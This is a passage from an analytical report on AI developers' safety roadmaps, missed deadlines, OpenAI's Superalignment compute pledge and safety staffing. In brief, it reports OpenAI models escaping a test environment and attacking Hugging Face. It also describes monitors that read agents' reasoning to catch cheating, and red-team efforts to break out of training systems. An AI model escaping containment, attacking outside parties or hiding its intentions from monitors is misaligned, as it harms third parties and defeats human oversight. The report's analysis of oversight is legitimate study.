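These rates exclude automated red-teaming because its target date hasn't passed. Including it would raise the generous rate to 71% (5 of 7) and lower the strict one to 29% (2 of 7). But a goal can be counted before its deadline only if the company finishes early, so including such goals makes any developer look more punctual than it is. The red-teaming goal should be added on 1 January, along with the two engineering projects due that day.

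Of the four goals that Anthropic met on the generous reading, one required choosing projects, two required writing documents and only one required building something. The two that it didn't meet in full and on time were more complicated, and their unfinished parts were physical protection and red-teaming of its own safety arguments. Apart from automated red-teaming, the goals that would add most to the company's ability to watch its own systems are still open, so a rate measured in December 2026 leaves out the hardest goals.

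Anthropic also stated how confident it was about meeting its original goals, but its confidence was a poor guide to the results. It was highly confident about the data retention report and about starting the moonshots, and it delivered both. It was also highly confident about the parts of the alignment assessments that didn't involve interpretability, but the red-teaming in those parts fell short. It had only moderate confidence in automated red-teaming, which it finished almost three months early. These cases are too few to measure calibration, but they give outsiders little reason to rely on the stated confidence for the goals due in January.

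### Who does the grading

Anthropic chose the goals, did the work and assigned every grade in the archive. It believes that it "broadly achieved" the moonshots, considers its policy document sufficient, and judges its automated attacks to be "more substantial in aggregate" than the public's. Each of these judgments may be right. Readers can see how the company graded its automated red-teaming because it set a test in advance and published the score, but for the security projects they have only a paragraph of description.

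Outside reviewers check the roadmap only indirectly. About once a year, Anthropic must commission a review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but that review doesn't cover substantive outcomes. A reviewer could confirm that the company maintained a roadmap without judging whether it reached any of the goals. Risk reports receive some outside review. For example, METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in the February report. Anthropic's own employees are probably best placed to dispute a grade, since all full-time staff can read the unredacted roadmap.

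The company also controls when the public hears about a result. Two security projects were due on 30 September and the constitution goal on 1 October, but Anthropic reported on all three on 19 October. In between, readers couldn't tell whether they were finished, late or abandoned. After Anthropic moved Phase 1 to 30 September, the roadmap page listed the deadline as 15 September for almost three months, apparently by mistake. Anyone who relied on that page would have recorded a 15-day delay, though there was none measured against the new date.

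Still, Anthropic has published a lot that makes it look worse, and its self-grading would be worth much less without this record. The archive keeps the old wording next to the new, so readers can see that the 90-day rule became easier to meet. The company also volunteered that it had dropped one check and done less red-teaming than it intended. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, was at first sceptical of the risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), his review of the August edition, he concedes that he was wrong, because Anthropic revealed alarming facts it could have withheld.

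### Gates against goals

Karnofsky's first argument against the gate is that it put pressure on judgement inside the company. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause, possibly for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he expected the pressure to grow.

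The ledger can't be used to test this claim because its goals concern safeguards, not what models can do. The risk reports offer some evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic gave itself a worse safety verdict than in February, according to The Next Web. This fits Karnofsky's prediction that the company would find it easier to be honest once a bad verdict no longer triggered a pause, but there may also have been more bad news by August. Anthropic also kept revising its thresholds after it removed the gate. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists two revisions to the threshold for automated research and one to the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons by July 2026. The gate therefore can't be the only cause of such revisions, and some probably reflect how hard the thresholds are to define.

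Karnofsky also complains that the gate distorted safety work. To pass the next thresholds, Anthropic would have needed to protect its models against state-backed hackers, and he saw no plausible way to do that within two years except by pausing or by restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar. The urgency that had produced ASL-3 disappeared. Staff could pursue long shots, or make small improvements and hope that the deadline did not arrive. He worries that the focus on stolen weights drew effort away from the many unglamorous fixes that improve a company's overall security.

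The delay to Phase 1 supports his point. Anthropic moved people from an ambitious project it had come to doubt to those unglamorous fixes. If a gate had required the ambitious project, the company couldn't have done this without changing its policy. But nobody outside the company can tell whether the trade was a good one, because it has published no measure of progress on the fixes.

Much of the disagreement is about why the gate worked. If it worked because it threatened sales, public goals will be much weaker. Karnofsky thinks it worked mostly because everyone in the company knew that the goal was official and that leadership supported it. If so, a roadmap could keep most of the effect. He points out that the same gate produced intense work on ASL-3, which was achievable, but little urgency about the next level, which wasn't. That comparison offers some support for his view, but ASL-3 was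 also much closer to a launch. A threat to sales would produce the same pattern, because people respond more strongly to a threat that is months away than to one that may be years away.

Automated red-teaming is the best evidence for Karnofsky's view. It was a difficult research problem, no product launch depended on it, and Anthropic finished early. However, it is unclear what would have happened without a public goal. The company had good reasons to build such a system anyway, because it finds weaknesses in days that public contests take months to find.

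Mowshowitz gives the opposing case in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that outsiders can only trust Anthropic, because it can change any goal whenever it likes and decides for itself whether its safety arguments are strong enough. "There is no pre-deployment gate mechanism here", he writes, and he considers such a gate the most important thing for the policy to have. He also worries that Anthropic will lose the practical ability to pause, because it no longer has to stay prepared to do so.

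His criticism is right about the rules but too pessimistic about how Anthropic has behaved so far. Of the twelve goals, the company has postponed one, loosened the wording of another and then retired it, and broadened a third. It hasn't dropped any goal before its deadline. If the goals had no binding force at all, the record would probably be worse. However, they were also easier to meet than the old gate, since Anthropic chose them partly for being achievable.

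The retired constitution goal is the hardest case for both men. Karnofsky can point to the check on training data, because a strict rule would have made staff keep running it after it found nothing new, which is the kind of waste he objects to. Mowshowitz can point to the red-teaming. Anthropic did less of it than planned, though it had been highly confident about the task, and it closed the goal with a short note that gave no reason. Under a gate, Anthropic would have had to finish the work or get the board's approval to change the policy. The policy mentions no such approval for changing a goal. Anthropic now has no dated goal for alignment, apart from the 90-day rule on updating the constitution, and it hasn't said when it will set one.

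Anthropic's old release gate could also be moved. It had an escape clause, and the company amended one of its standards in the same month it had to comply. But the old policy was harder to change than the new goals are. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and needed a year to get it, while moving the Phase 1 deadline took only a log entry.

Williams and Freund take a middle position. They disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because dropping the pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They warmed to it because they had never thought a pause likely, and because they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company won't keep. In their view, the roadmap makes it easier to judge whether Anthropic's plans are realistic. The ledger supports this view, since nobody could have calculated an on-time rate for the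 old policy's undefined higher levels. Williams and Freund also correctly warned that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

They suggest that the company commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. This would help, but its effect would depend on what the minimum covers. Anthropic delayed Phase 1 by moving resources from one security goal to another, which a minimum for the whole roadmap would not have prevented. A minimum for each goal would have prevented the move, but also whatever benefit it brought. A simpler remedy would be to publish how many people work on each goal, so that outsiders could at least see what the company gave up.

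No other developer appears to publish a comparable roadmap. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) compares the plans of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It describes thresholds and the committees that respond when a model reaches one, and promises of that kind have no dates. In March 2026 Williams and Freund hoped that other companies would adopt roadmaps, and Anthropic was still expressing that hope in October. Without a second roadmap, nobody can say whether an on-time rate between 33% and 67% is good or bad for an AI developer. Competitors have a reason not to publish one, because a company that names a date draws criticism, as xAI did, while Mistral named no date and drew none.

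## Why target dates are set too early

Researchers have compared plans with results in other fields for decades, and their findings offer a rough benchmark for an on-time rate. Plans are often too optimistic. The people who set a date may misjudge how long the work will take, and they may also benefit from announcing an early date, whether or not they believe it. Better forecasting can reduce the misjudgement but doesn't change the incentive to announce an early date.

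### Honest error

The planning fallacy is the tendency to believe that your own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described it in 1979. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested it by telephoning 37 psychology students in Canada who were finishing an honours thesis. Each student gave three predicted submission dates: a best guess, a date if everything went as well as possible, and a date if everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in.

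The students' average best guess was 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5 days, or 64% longer. Only 30% finished by their best guess, and only about half finished by their worst-case date. These averages leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later, so the real average delay was longer.

Students who predicted a later date still tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77. An outsider might similarly be able to use a company's dates to tell which of its projects will finish first, even if all the dates are too early.

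In a later experiment, Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while they predicted when they would finish an assignment. Plans for the task made up 71% of their thoughts, past experience 7% and possible problems 3%. When students explained earlier delays, they blamed temporary causes more often for their own delays than for a friend's, which made their own record seem irrelevant. Working in a group can make this worse. A 2005 study summarised by the British Psychological Society found that people who estimated times together focused more on positive factors, such as their team-mates' ability.

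Thesis predictions are good evidence of honest error because a student gains little by giving a researcher an early date. But writing a thesis is only loosely like building a testing team, since one person writes a thesis and these students were already near the end. *Backward planning*, a study of how people predict completion times, distinguishes the hours a task takes from the date it is finished, which also depends on outside factors such as competing work. A company building a testing team faces many more outside factors than a student does, including candidates who turn down offers and other teams that need the same chips.

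Large construction projects involve more people and more politics. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports average cost overruns of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads, with no improvement over 70 years. These figures measure spending on physical works, so they are a poor guide to how many days late a small team would be. They are more relevant to a new government testing body, which also has to win public funding.

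Software projects are the closest comparison, since testers spend much of their time writing and running software. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003) found that 60–80% of projects ran over budget or schedule, typically needing 30–40% more money or effort than planned. Only one of the surveys it reviewed measured the length of the delay, which was 22%. That survey covered 72 American projects from around 1980, and 65% of them finished late. Anthropic's on-time rate of 33% to 67% therefore looks no worse than the rate for ordinary software projects at the time, though none of the surveys used a random sample.

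*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) uses a much larger data set of 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. In this data set, however, the median project cost about what its planners expected, and underruns were about as common as overruns. The average project still cost 1.8 times its estimate, because a few went far over budget. One with a budget of $1,500 cost $425,000. The data exclude cancelled projects, so the full record is probably worse. Delays followed the same pattern in the projects with schedule data. Adding a fixed 30% to every schedule would therefore be too much for many projects and far too little for the worst ones.

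### Five parts that must all be ready

Suppose a testing team needs staff, computing power, a test design, access to the model, and a legal agreement on what the testers may see and publish. Each part has an 85% chance of being ready by the target date. If the parts are independent, the chance that all five are ready is the product of their chances:

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.44

The team is more likely than not to start late, even though a manager who asks about each of the five parts gets a reassuring answer every time. For the team to have an 85% chance of starting on time, each part would need about a 97% chance of being ready.

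In practice the parts affect one another, which can change the result a great deal:

| How the delays are related | Chance that all five are ready |
|---|---|
| All five are late together or not at all | 85% |
| One shared cause produces most delays | 68% |
| Independent | 44% |
| Two parts are never late together | 25% |

The 68% figure is based on a 10% chance that the company moves everyone to an urgent product launch, which delays all five parts. Otherwise, each part independently has a 94.4% chance of being ready, which keeps each part's overall chance at 85%. The 25% figure is the lowest possible chance that all five parts are ready. It applies if no two parts are ever late together, because the five 15% risks then add up to a 75% chance of delay. This could happen if the parts compete for the same budget, so that rescuing one delays another.

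Tasks are more likely to all finish on time if their delays share a cause than if the delays are independent, but when that cause occurs, nothing is ready. Delays also add up when each task depends on the one before, as when testers can't get access until the lawyers sign and can't finish the test design without access. Three 30-day delays add 90 days in sequence but only 30 in parallel. Flyvbjerg and colleagues used a computer simulation to show that chain reactions of this kind could produce the extreme overruns in their data.

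### What an early date is worth

Announcing a target date brings immediate benefits. Governments hosting a summit want commitments to list at the end, and a company that launches a model without a safety report can answer questions by saying when it will publish one. An executive at a parliamentary hearing who names a month is likely to face fewer follow-up questions than one who says "we don't know".

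The cost of missing the date comes months later, if it comes at all. By then the event is over, many people have forgotten the date, and the person who announced it may have changed jobs. An early date is worth announcing whenever

gain today > chance of a miss × chance that anyone notices × cost of a noticed miss

The five independent parts above give a 56% chance of a miss. If outsiders notice half of all misses, the penalty for a noticed miss would have to be about 3.6 times the benefit of the announcement for the early date to stop being worthwhile. The penalty is larger under a release gate than for a public goal, where it may be only a critical article.

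*Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) defines strategic misrepresentation as the deliberate distortion of information to gain an advantage. Flyvbjerg uses the concept to explain why promoters of large projects underestimate costs and overestimate benefits. Cities compete for national rail funding, so a city that submits honest figures loses to those that don't. AI companies compete for the goodwill of regulators and customers, and an honest date a year away can look bad beside a rival's promise of three months. But AI companies can avoid the comparison by not naming a date, which rail promoters seeking approval can't easily do.

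Dates can also be too early without anyone lying. Suppose three managers estimate that a job will take 80, 100 and 120 days, and it takes 100. If the company picks the manager with the shortest estimate, its plan will be 20 days too short. An InfoQ article on software estimation describes this effect in clients who choose suppliers on price, and so tend to pick the ones that have underestimated the work. In-house projects, which face less price competition, show no such tendency to overrun.

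Economists call a message *cheap talk* when sending it takes no money or effort, it doesn't bind the sender and the listener can't check it at the time. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. If a company knows whether its tests will take six months or twelve, and "six months" gets a better reception either way, it will always say six months. The listener then learns nothing, and a company that can deliver in six months has no way to prove it.

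Once a target date passes, it is easy to check whether the company met it, so the date is not pure cheap talk. If missing a date hurts a company enough, slow companies will stop naming early dates, and outsiders can believe the early dates that other companies still set.

### Telling error from incentive

Internal schedules would be the best evidence of whether a company set a target date too early by mistake or deliberately. If it announced a September date while its engineers expected to finish in December, the date was not an honest mistake. If the internal and announced dates matched, that would suggest a mistake, although people can also talk themselves into believing a convenient date.

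Outsiders could also compare dates set under different amounts of pressure. Flyvbjerg expects misrepresentation to explain more, and honest optimism less, as political and organisational pressure rises. If a company's summit promises slip much further than its routine goals of similar difficulty, incentives are the likelier cause. The contrast between competitive and in-house software projects fits this pattern, but it could come entirely from how clients choose among honest bids.

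A lack of improvement over time is less informative. Flyvbjerg argues that if poor data and methods caused the errors in transport forecasts, professionals would have corrected them over the decades. That is a good argument against poor data as the cause but a weaker one against honest optimism, which also persists despite experience. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they had finished about two thirds of their past projects later than expected, yet students in the experiments were still confident about their next projects.

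Flyvbjerg also cites interviews in which transport project managers confirmed that they were under pressure to make their figures look good. No comparable interviews or internal schedules appear to be public for AI companies. xAI announced the date for its final framework on the opening day of the Paris summit, when announcing one was most useful to it, but a company that sincerely expected to meet the date could have done the same. Anthropic finished its automated red-teaming early, which counts against the idea that it always names the earliest date outsiders will believe. However, a company that expects outsiders to count its missed goals also has a reason to choose later dates that it can easily meet.

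The rubric by Alaga and colleagues has separate grades for how difficult a framework's commitments are to meet and how likely the company is to comply with them. Graders who see only public documents would have to guess at much of the likelihood of compliance. The paper also proposes audits by a third party with access to confidential information and key staff. An auditor with that access could compare internal schedules with public dates.

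### Forecasting from past projects

The standard correction for honest error is reference class forecasting, which bases a forecast on how similar projects turned out instead of on the details of the plan. Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members expected to need 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this record but had still given an optimistic estimate. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

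The method has three steps. For example, a company might promise on 1 March to have a team testing its models' hacking abilities by 1 September, 184 days later.

1. **Choose the reference class.** The past projects must be similar enough to be comparable and numerous enough to show a pattern. The company finds ten projects in which an organisation hired specialists and built new tests.
2. **Work out the distribution.** It divides the time each project took by the time planned. The results are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.4, and one project never finished.
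3. **Place the new project in the distribution.** It multiplies 184 days by the ratio that matches the certainty it wants.

| Past projects finished by this point | Multiply the plan by | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 1.0 | 1 September |
| 5 of 10 | 1.2 | 8 October |
| 8 of 10 | 1.8 | 26 January |
| 9 of 10 | 2.4 | Mid-May |

On this record, the promised date has a 30% chance of being met. No date, however late, has more than a 90% chance, because one of the ten projects was never completed. These percentages are rough because they come from only ten projects.

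How certain a target date needs to be depends on how much harm a delay would do. The UK's Department for Transport, which adopted the method in 2004, advises adding 15% to a road budget for an even chance of staying within it, and 32% for an 80% chance. If a model's release depends on the testing team, 26 January is a more sensible date to plan around than 8 October. Flyvbjerg would allow a smaller addition only if the planners had evidence that they estimate better than their predecessors.

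Flyvbjerg accepts that a reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technology. But even if nobody has done this kind of testing before, an AI company can separately forecast the familiar tasks involved, such as hiring staff, buying computing power and negotiating contracts. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) cites research on large IT projects in which managers' belief that their project was unique was one of the most reliable predictors of an unusually large overrun.

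The method has limits even when planners are honest. In another experiment by Buehler and colleagues, some students had to describe how their past experience might apply to a new assignment before predicting when they would finish it. On average, their predictions were no longer optimistic, and 60% finished by the date they predicted, compared with 29% of students who got no such instructions. But their individual predictions were still wrong by about two days, the same as everyone else's, because they were now too late as often as too early. A company's predictions could likewise be right on average without showing which tests will be late.

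Reference class forecasting also can't help when a company wants the date to be too early. In such cases, Flyvbjerg recommends independent review and penalties for people who repeatedly produce misleading forecasts.

### The case for ambitious dates

Setting a later deadline can delay delivery. In the same experiment, the students had either one week or two to finish a computer exercise that took about an hour. Those with one week finished after 4.3 days on average, and those with two weeks after 9.1. If the invented company moved its deadline to 26 January, its staff might well use the extra time. This is the reasoning behind the "forcing function" defence of public goals.

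Whether a date is met may depend on who sets it. When Buehler and colleagues asked students about their coursework, 81% of those with an external deadline met it, but only 39% finished by the earlier date they had predicted. The rush to publish frameworks around the Paris summit looks like a similar response to an external deadline. A company's own roadmap is closer to a self-imposed deadline, and the evidence that those work is much weaker than it seemed until recently.

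In the most famous experiment on the subject, Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) reported giving 60 students three texts to proofread within 21 days. One group had a deadline every week, another chose its own deadlines, and the third had only a final deadline. The group with weekly deadlines supposedly corrected 136 errors on average, compared with 71 for the group with only a final deadline, and the group that chose its own did moderately well.

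These results can no longer count as evidence. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026) found in the data file that 18 of the 20 people in the single-deadline group had a "twin" with identical scores on each of the three texts. They concluded that someone had tampered with the data or made them up. According to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026), the journal retracted the paper on 2 September 2026, and Wertenbroch, who had asked for the retraction, accepts that the results are false. Ariely has said that the data can't be trusted and that he doesn't know how this happened.

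In *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 participants. About nine in ten of those who could set themselves binding deadlines did so. Yet neither self-imposed nor weekly deadlines had a detectable effect on errors found, days late or money earned. Many participants never submitted all three texts, which makes a small effect hard to rule out, but an effect close to the size reported in the original study would have shown up.

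Intermediate deadlines may even make people less likely to finish. Hyndman and Bisin describe an experiment in which Burger and colleagues (2011) offered people $95 to study for 75 hours over five weeks. More than 60% of those who could spread the hours as they liked finished, compared with about 40% of those with a weekly quota. A quota leaves people less room to recover from a bad week.

The experiments most relevant to safety capacity may be those in *Finishing on time* (Buehler, Peetz and Griffin, 2010), which nudged people into predicting an earlier or later finish. Early predictions affected when people finished tasks they could do in one sitting, but not tasks that needed several sessions. An ambitious date might therefore help a company publish a document it has nearly written, but help much less with building a testing team, which takes months.

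All these experiments tested individuals on small tasks. A public date can also help a company in ways the experiments didn't measure, for example by giving several departments the same deadline or making it harder for managers to move staff elsewhere. So there is a reasonable case for setting ambitious dates inside a company, but a weak one for giving outsiders the same dates as forecasts. The invented company could tell its staff to aim for 1 September and tell the public that it sees an 80% chance of being ready by 26 January. Anthropic already states its confidence in some goals in words. If it used percentages, outsiders could eventually check whether it meets about 80% of the dates it gives an 80% chance of meeting.

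## Staff and computing power inside the companies

A company that promises a safety team has to supply it with people and chips that its product teams also want. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team a large, specified percentage of its computing power, but it disbanded the team less than eleven months later.

### The Superalignment team

In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), OpenAI promised a research team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, aimed to work out within four years how people can control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It planned to build an AI system about as good at this research as a human, then run it on vast amounts of computing power.

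Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, Fortune, 2024). OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

A few days later, six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it had never received anything close to 20%. According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the team got its chips through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassess every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage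 blocked its more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning, in July. Both accounts could be true, but a shortage that began in November would be partly the result of a boardroom fight, while one that began in July would mean OpenAI probably never budgeted for the pledge.

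All six sources were anonymous, and Fortune published no budget documents. People who lose a fight over resources may also exaggerate how badly they were treated. But the sources had good reasons to stay anonymous, since they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, and Leike wrote under his own name that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and saying that the company needed to keep improving its safety work. They favoured testing models under development over theories about future ones. According to Kahn, the reply didn't address the 20%.

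### Three ways to calculate 20%

One of the sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate its share, and suggested three possibilities. To compare them, let 100 units be the work that all the chips OpenAI had secured in July 2023 could do in a year. The team closed about 87% of the way through the first year. If the company spread each year's share evenly, it would have owed the following:

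| Reading of the pledge | Owed by mid-May 2024 | Owed by July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 17 units | 80 units |
| 5% a year | 4 units | 20 units |
| 1% a year for three years, then 17% | 1 unit | 20 units |

If the sources are right, the team did not get the computing power that the first reading required. A team with a steady 5% would also have received far less than 20%, so the sources' account can't show whether OpenAI broke the pledge under the second reading. Under the third, nobody can show a breach until the four years end in July 2027, because even if OpenAI had provided nothing for three years, it could still deliver all 20 units in the fourth.

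Waiting would also let OpenAI keep the pledge with a much smaller share of its capacity, because the pledge covers only the computing power secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's capacity tripled every year, the full 20 units would be 0.7% of a year's capacity by July 2026. The researchers would still get the same amount of computing power, but too late for most of the work they had planned.

It is also unclear which teams were supposed to receive the computing power. OpenAI had promised it to a research problem and expected "many teams" to contribute, so work elsewhere in the company could count. But OpenAI also called the Superalignment team its main bet in basic research on the problem, so it seems unlikely that other teams were using most of the 20%.

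OpenAI described its commitment more loosely in 2024. Five US senators wrote to ask whether the company would honour its commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would, over multiple years (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, 2024). Altman then posted that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company" (reproduced by NDTV). That could include work on making ChatGPT safer, whereas the original announcement said that the new team's work would be in addition to such efforts. Altman also left out the words "secured to date", so, read literally, he promised a share of a much larger total, but for a much wider range of work.

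OpenAI very likely broke the promise as most readers would have understood it. The public evidence isn't enough to show that it broke the promise as literally worded, and the company does not appear to have published the figures that would settle the question.

### Closures and departures since 2024

Closing a team doesn't always reduce the number of people doing its work. OpenAI said it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw some merit in this, though he accepted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building a model may find problems earlier, but they may lose their own budget and a manager whose main job is to defend it.

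Some people leave the company instead of moving to another team. In late 2024, OpenAI told Rosie Campbell that it would dissolve its AGI Readiness team (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as a person across most tasks). Members could look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell found none that focused on the work she wanted to do and left, according to Piedmont Exedra's report of her 2026 court testimony.

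In early 2026 OpenAI also closed its Mission Alignment team and transferred its seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The closure probably reduced safety capacity only slightly, since the team's job was to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left the company by August.

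The changes that summer affected testing more directly. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, whose work included evaluations of dangerous capabilities, left in July. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.

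The Financial Times then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. This was weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks, such as biology and hacking. Nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI says that the people in charge of these areas all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, so one person can still see all the results. It is unclear how many people have time to combine them.

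Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists two more departures: the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. These departures suggest that OpenAI was losing experienced safety leaders while it had an urgent security problem to fix. But OpenAI was also replacing its business leaders before an expected stock market listing, and its chief revenue officer left in the same month, so the list isn't good evidence that the company was targeting safety staff.

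### How large the teams are now

Companies publish very little about the size of their safety teams. For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked developers how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five companies returned the survey, but only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Its team works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks, so the figure is a poor measure of research into future risks.

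OpenAI listed eight safety subteams and projects. Anthropic and Meta also named teams but didn't say how many people worked on them. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which didn't return the survey. OpenAI named Heidecke as a leader and Preparedness as a subteam, but within about two months of the survey's cut-off in early June, he had left and the company was disputing whether Preparedness still existed.

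For computing power, the best recent figure is again 20%, but it measures something different. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring would then make up about 17% of the new total (20 parts in 120). This is a large expense, and it would fit Altman's 2024 description of safety efforts across the company. It wouldn't fulfil the 2023 pledge, because monitoring today's models for bad behaviour is different from working out how to control much smarter ones.

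The monitoring also shows how quickly a company can redirect chips when it thinks a problem is urgent. When a safety team is short of computing power, the company has usually decided to use its chips elsewhere. A staff shortage, however, can last for months after the company decides to fix it.

### Why new staff arrive late

A manager who gets approval to hire ten testers may wait months before they can start work. The company has to find candidates, interview them and persuade them to accept. New hires may have to give their current employer several months' notice, and some need security clearance before they can see sensitive material, which is a particular problem for government institutes. After they start, they still have to learn how the company's models, tools and tests work, and other people leave in the meantime.

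Newcomers also slow down the people already there. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to interrupt their own work to train the new ones, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. The number of possible pairs rises from 45 in a team of ten to 435 in a team of thirty. Brooks's law, as programmers call it, is a rule of thumb that applies best when the deadline is close, because a team with enough time can recover the hours it spends on training.

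Suppose a company has a testing team of 10 on 1 January and announces that it will have 30 by the end of the year. It opens two posts a month and fills them all. In theory, it will finish with 34 people, more than it promised.

But each new post takes seven months to produce useful work, four to hire someone and three to train them. A post that opens in June won't produce a working tester until the following January, so only the posts from the first five months count by the deadline, and they add ten people. If 20% of trained staff leave each year, the original team will have shrunk to eight by then, and a few of the new hires may have left too. That leaves about 18 trained people at the end of the year.

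Training makes the shortage worse. In the table, each trainee takes up a fifth of an experienced colleague's time, and nobody leaves during training. The last column shows the number of trained staff minus the time they spend training others.

| Date | Trained staff | Trainees | Staff time left for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| End of July | 8.8 | 6 | 7.6 |
| End of December | 17.6 | 6 | 16.4 |
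| End of August, second year | 30.2 | 6 | 29.0 |

For the first seven months, the hiring drive reduces the amount of testing the team can do. In July, the team can do about a quarter less than before the company decided to triple its size. It reaches 30 trained people in August of the second year, eight months late. An announcement in December of the first year might still sound good, because the company would have about 24 people on the payroll, including six who can't yet do the job.

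Hiring faster would leave experienced staff less time for their own work. To have 30 trained people on time, the company would need to open nearly five posts a month. By July, fewer than nine experienced people would be spending almost a third of their time training about fourteen newcomers. It would be better to start recruiting eight months earlier, before the company announces the date. The company could also transfer staff who already know its systems, though this would leave gaps in their old teams. OpenAI transferred researchers from its earlier alignment team when it set up Superalignment.

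The lag also means that reorganisations waste much of the time spent bringing in new staff. If OpenAI had opened a post on the day it announced Superalignment, the new researcher would, at this pace, have become useful in February 2024, only three months before the team closed.

### How far AI tools can help

AI can already do some safety work that would be too much for any number of new staff. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that one of its most capable models reads the full record of what its standard internal coding agents do, including their reasoning, and alerts staff to suspicious actions. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its secure training systems, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Anthropic's automated red-teaming, which outperformed the public's best jailbreaks, also uses a model to do work that had required many skilled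 people.

If these AI tools took over half of every trained employee's work, the 16.4 people available to the invented team in December could do as much as about 33 could before, and the company would have the capacity it promised. AI could also speed up training. Cutting it from three months to one would give the team about 21 trained people by December instead of 18. But AI would do little to shorten notice periods.

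The tools also need staff to decide what to monitor, investigate alerts and check that the monitor works. OpenAI points out that a model is easier to catch cheating if it writes down its intention to cheat, so staff have to keep measuring how much its models reveal. The tools also use a lot of computing power, as the 20% overhead shows. A safety team that relies on them can do more with fewer people, but it becomes more vulnerable to the kind of budget decisions Superalignment's researchers complained about.

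The gain from AI tools also depends on how much there is to test. If AI doubles the safety team's capacity but also doubles the number of models and agents to check, the team is as short of people as before. OpenAI said in November 2026 that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases, even though its strongest models were helping to test its defences. It didn't say how much of the delay came from a lack of staff, but AI tools had not sped up safety work enough to keep pace with the models.

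## Tests that are not ready when the models are

Extra staff and faster tools help a company run the tests it already has. But when a company promises a new evaluation by a certain date, it may not yet know how to measure the danger. The date is then a forecast of when researchers will work out how, which is much harder to predict than how long a familiar job will take.

### From a worry to a usable test

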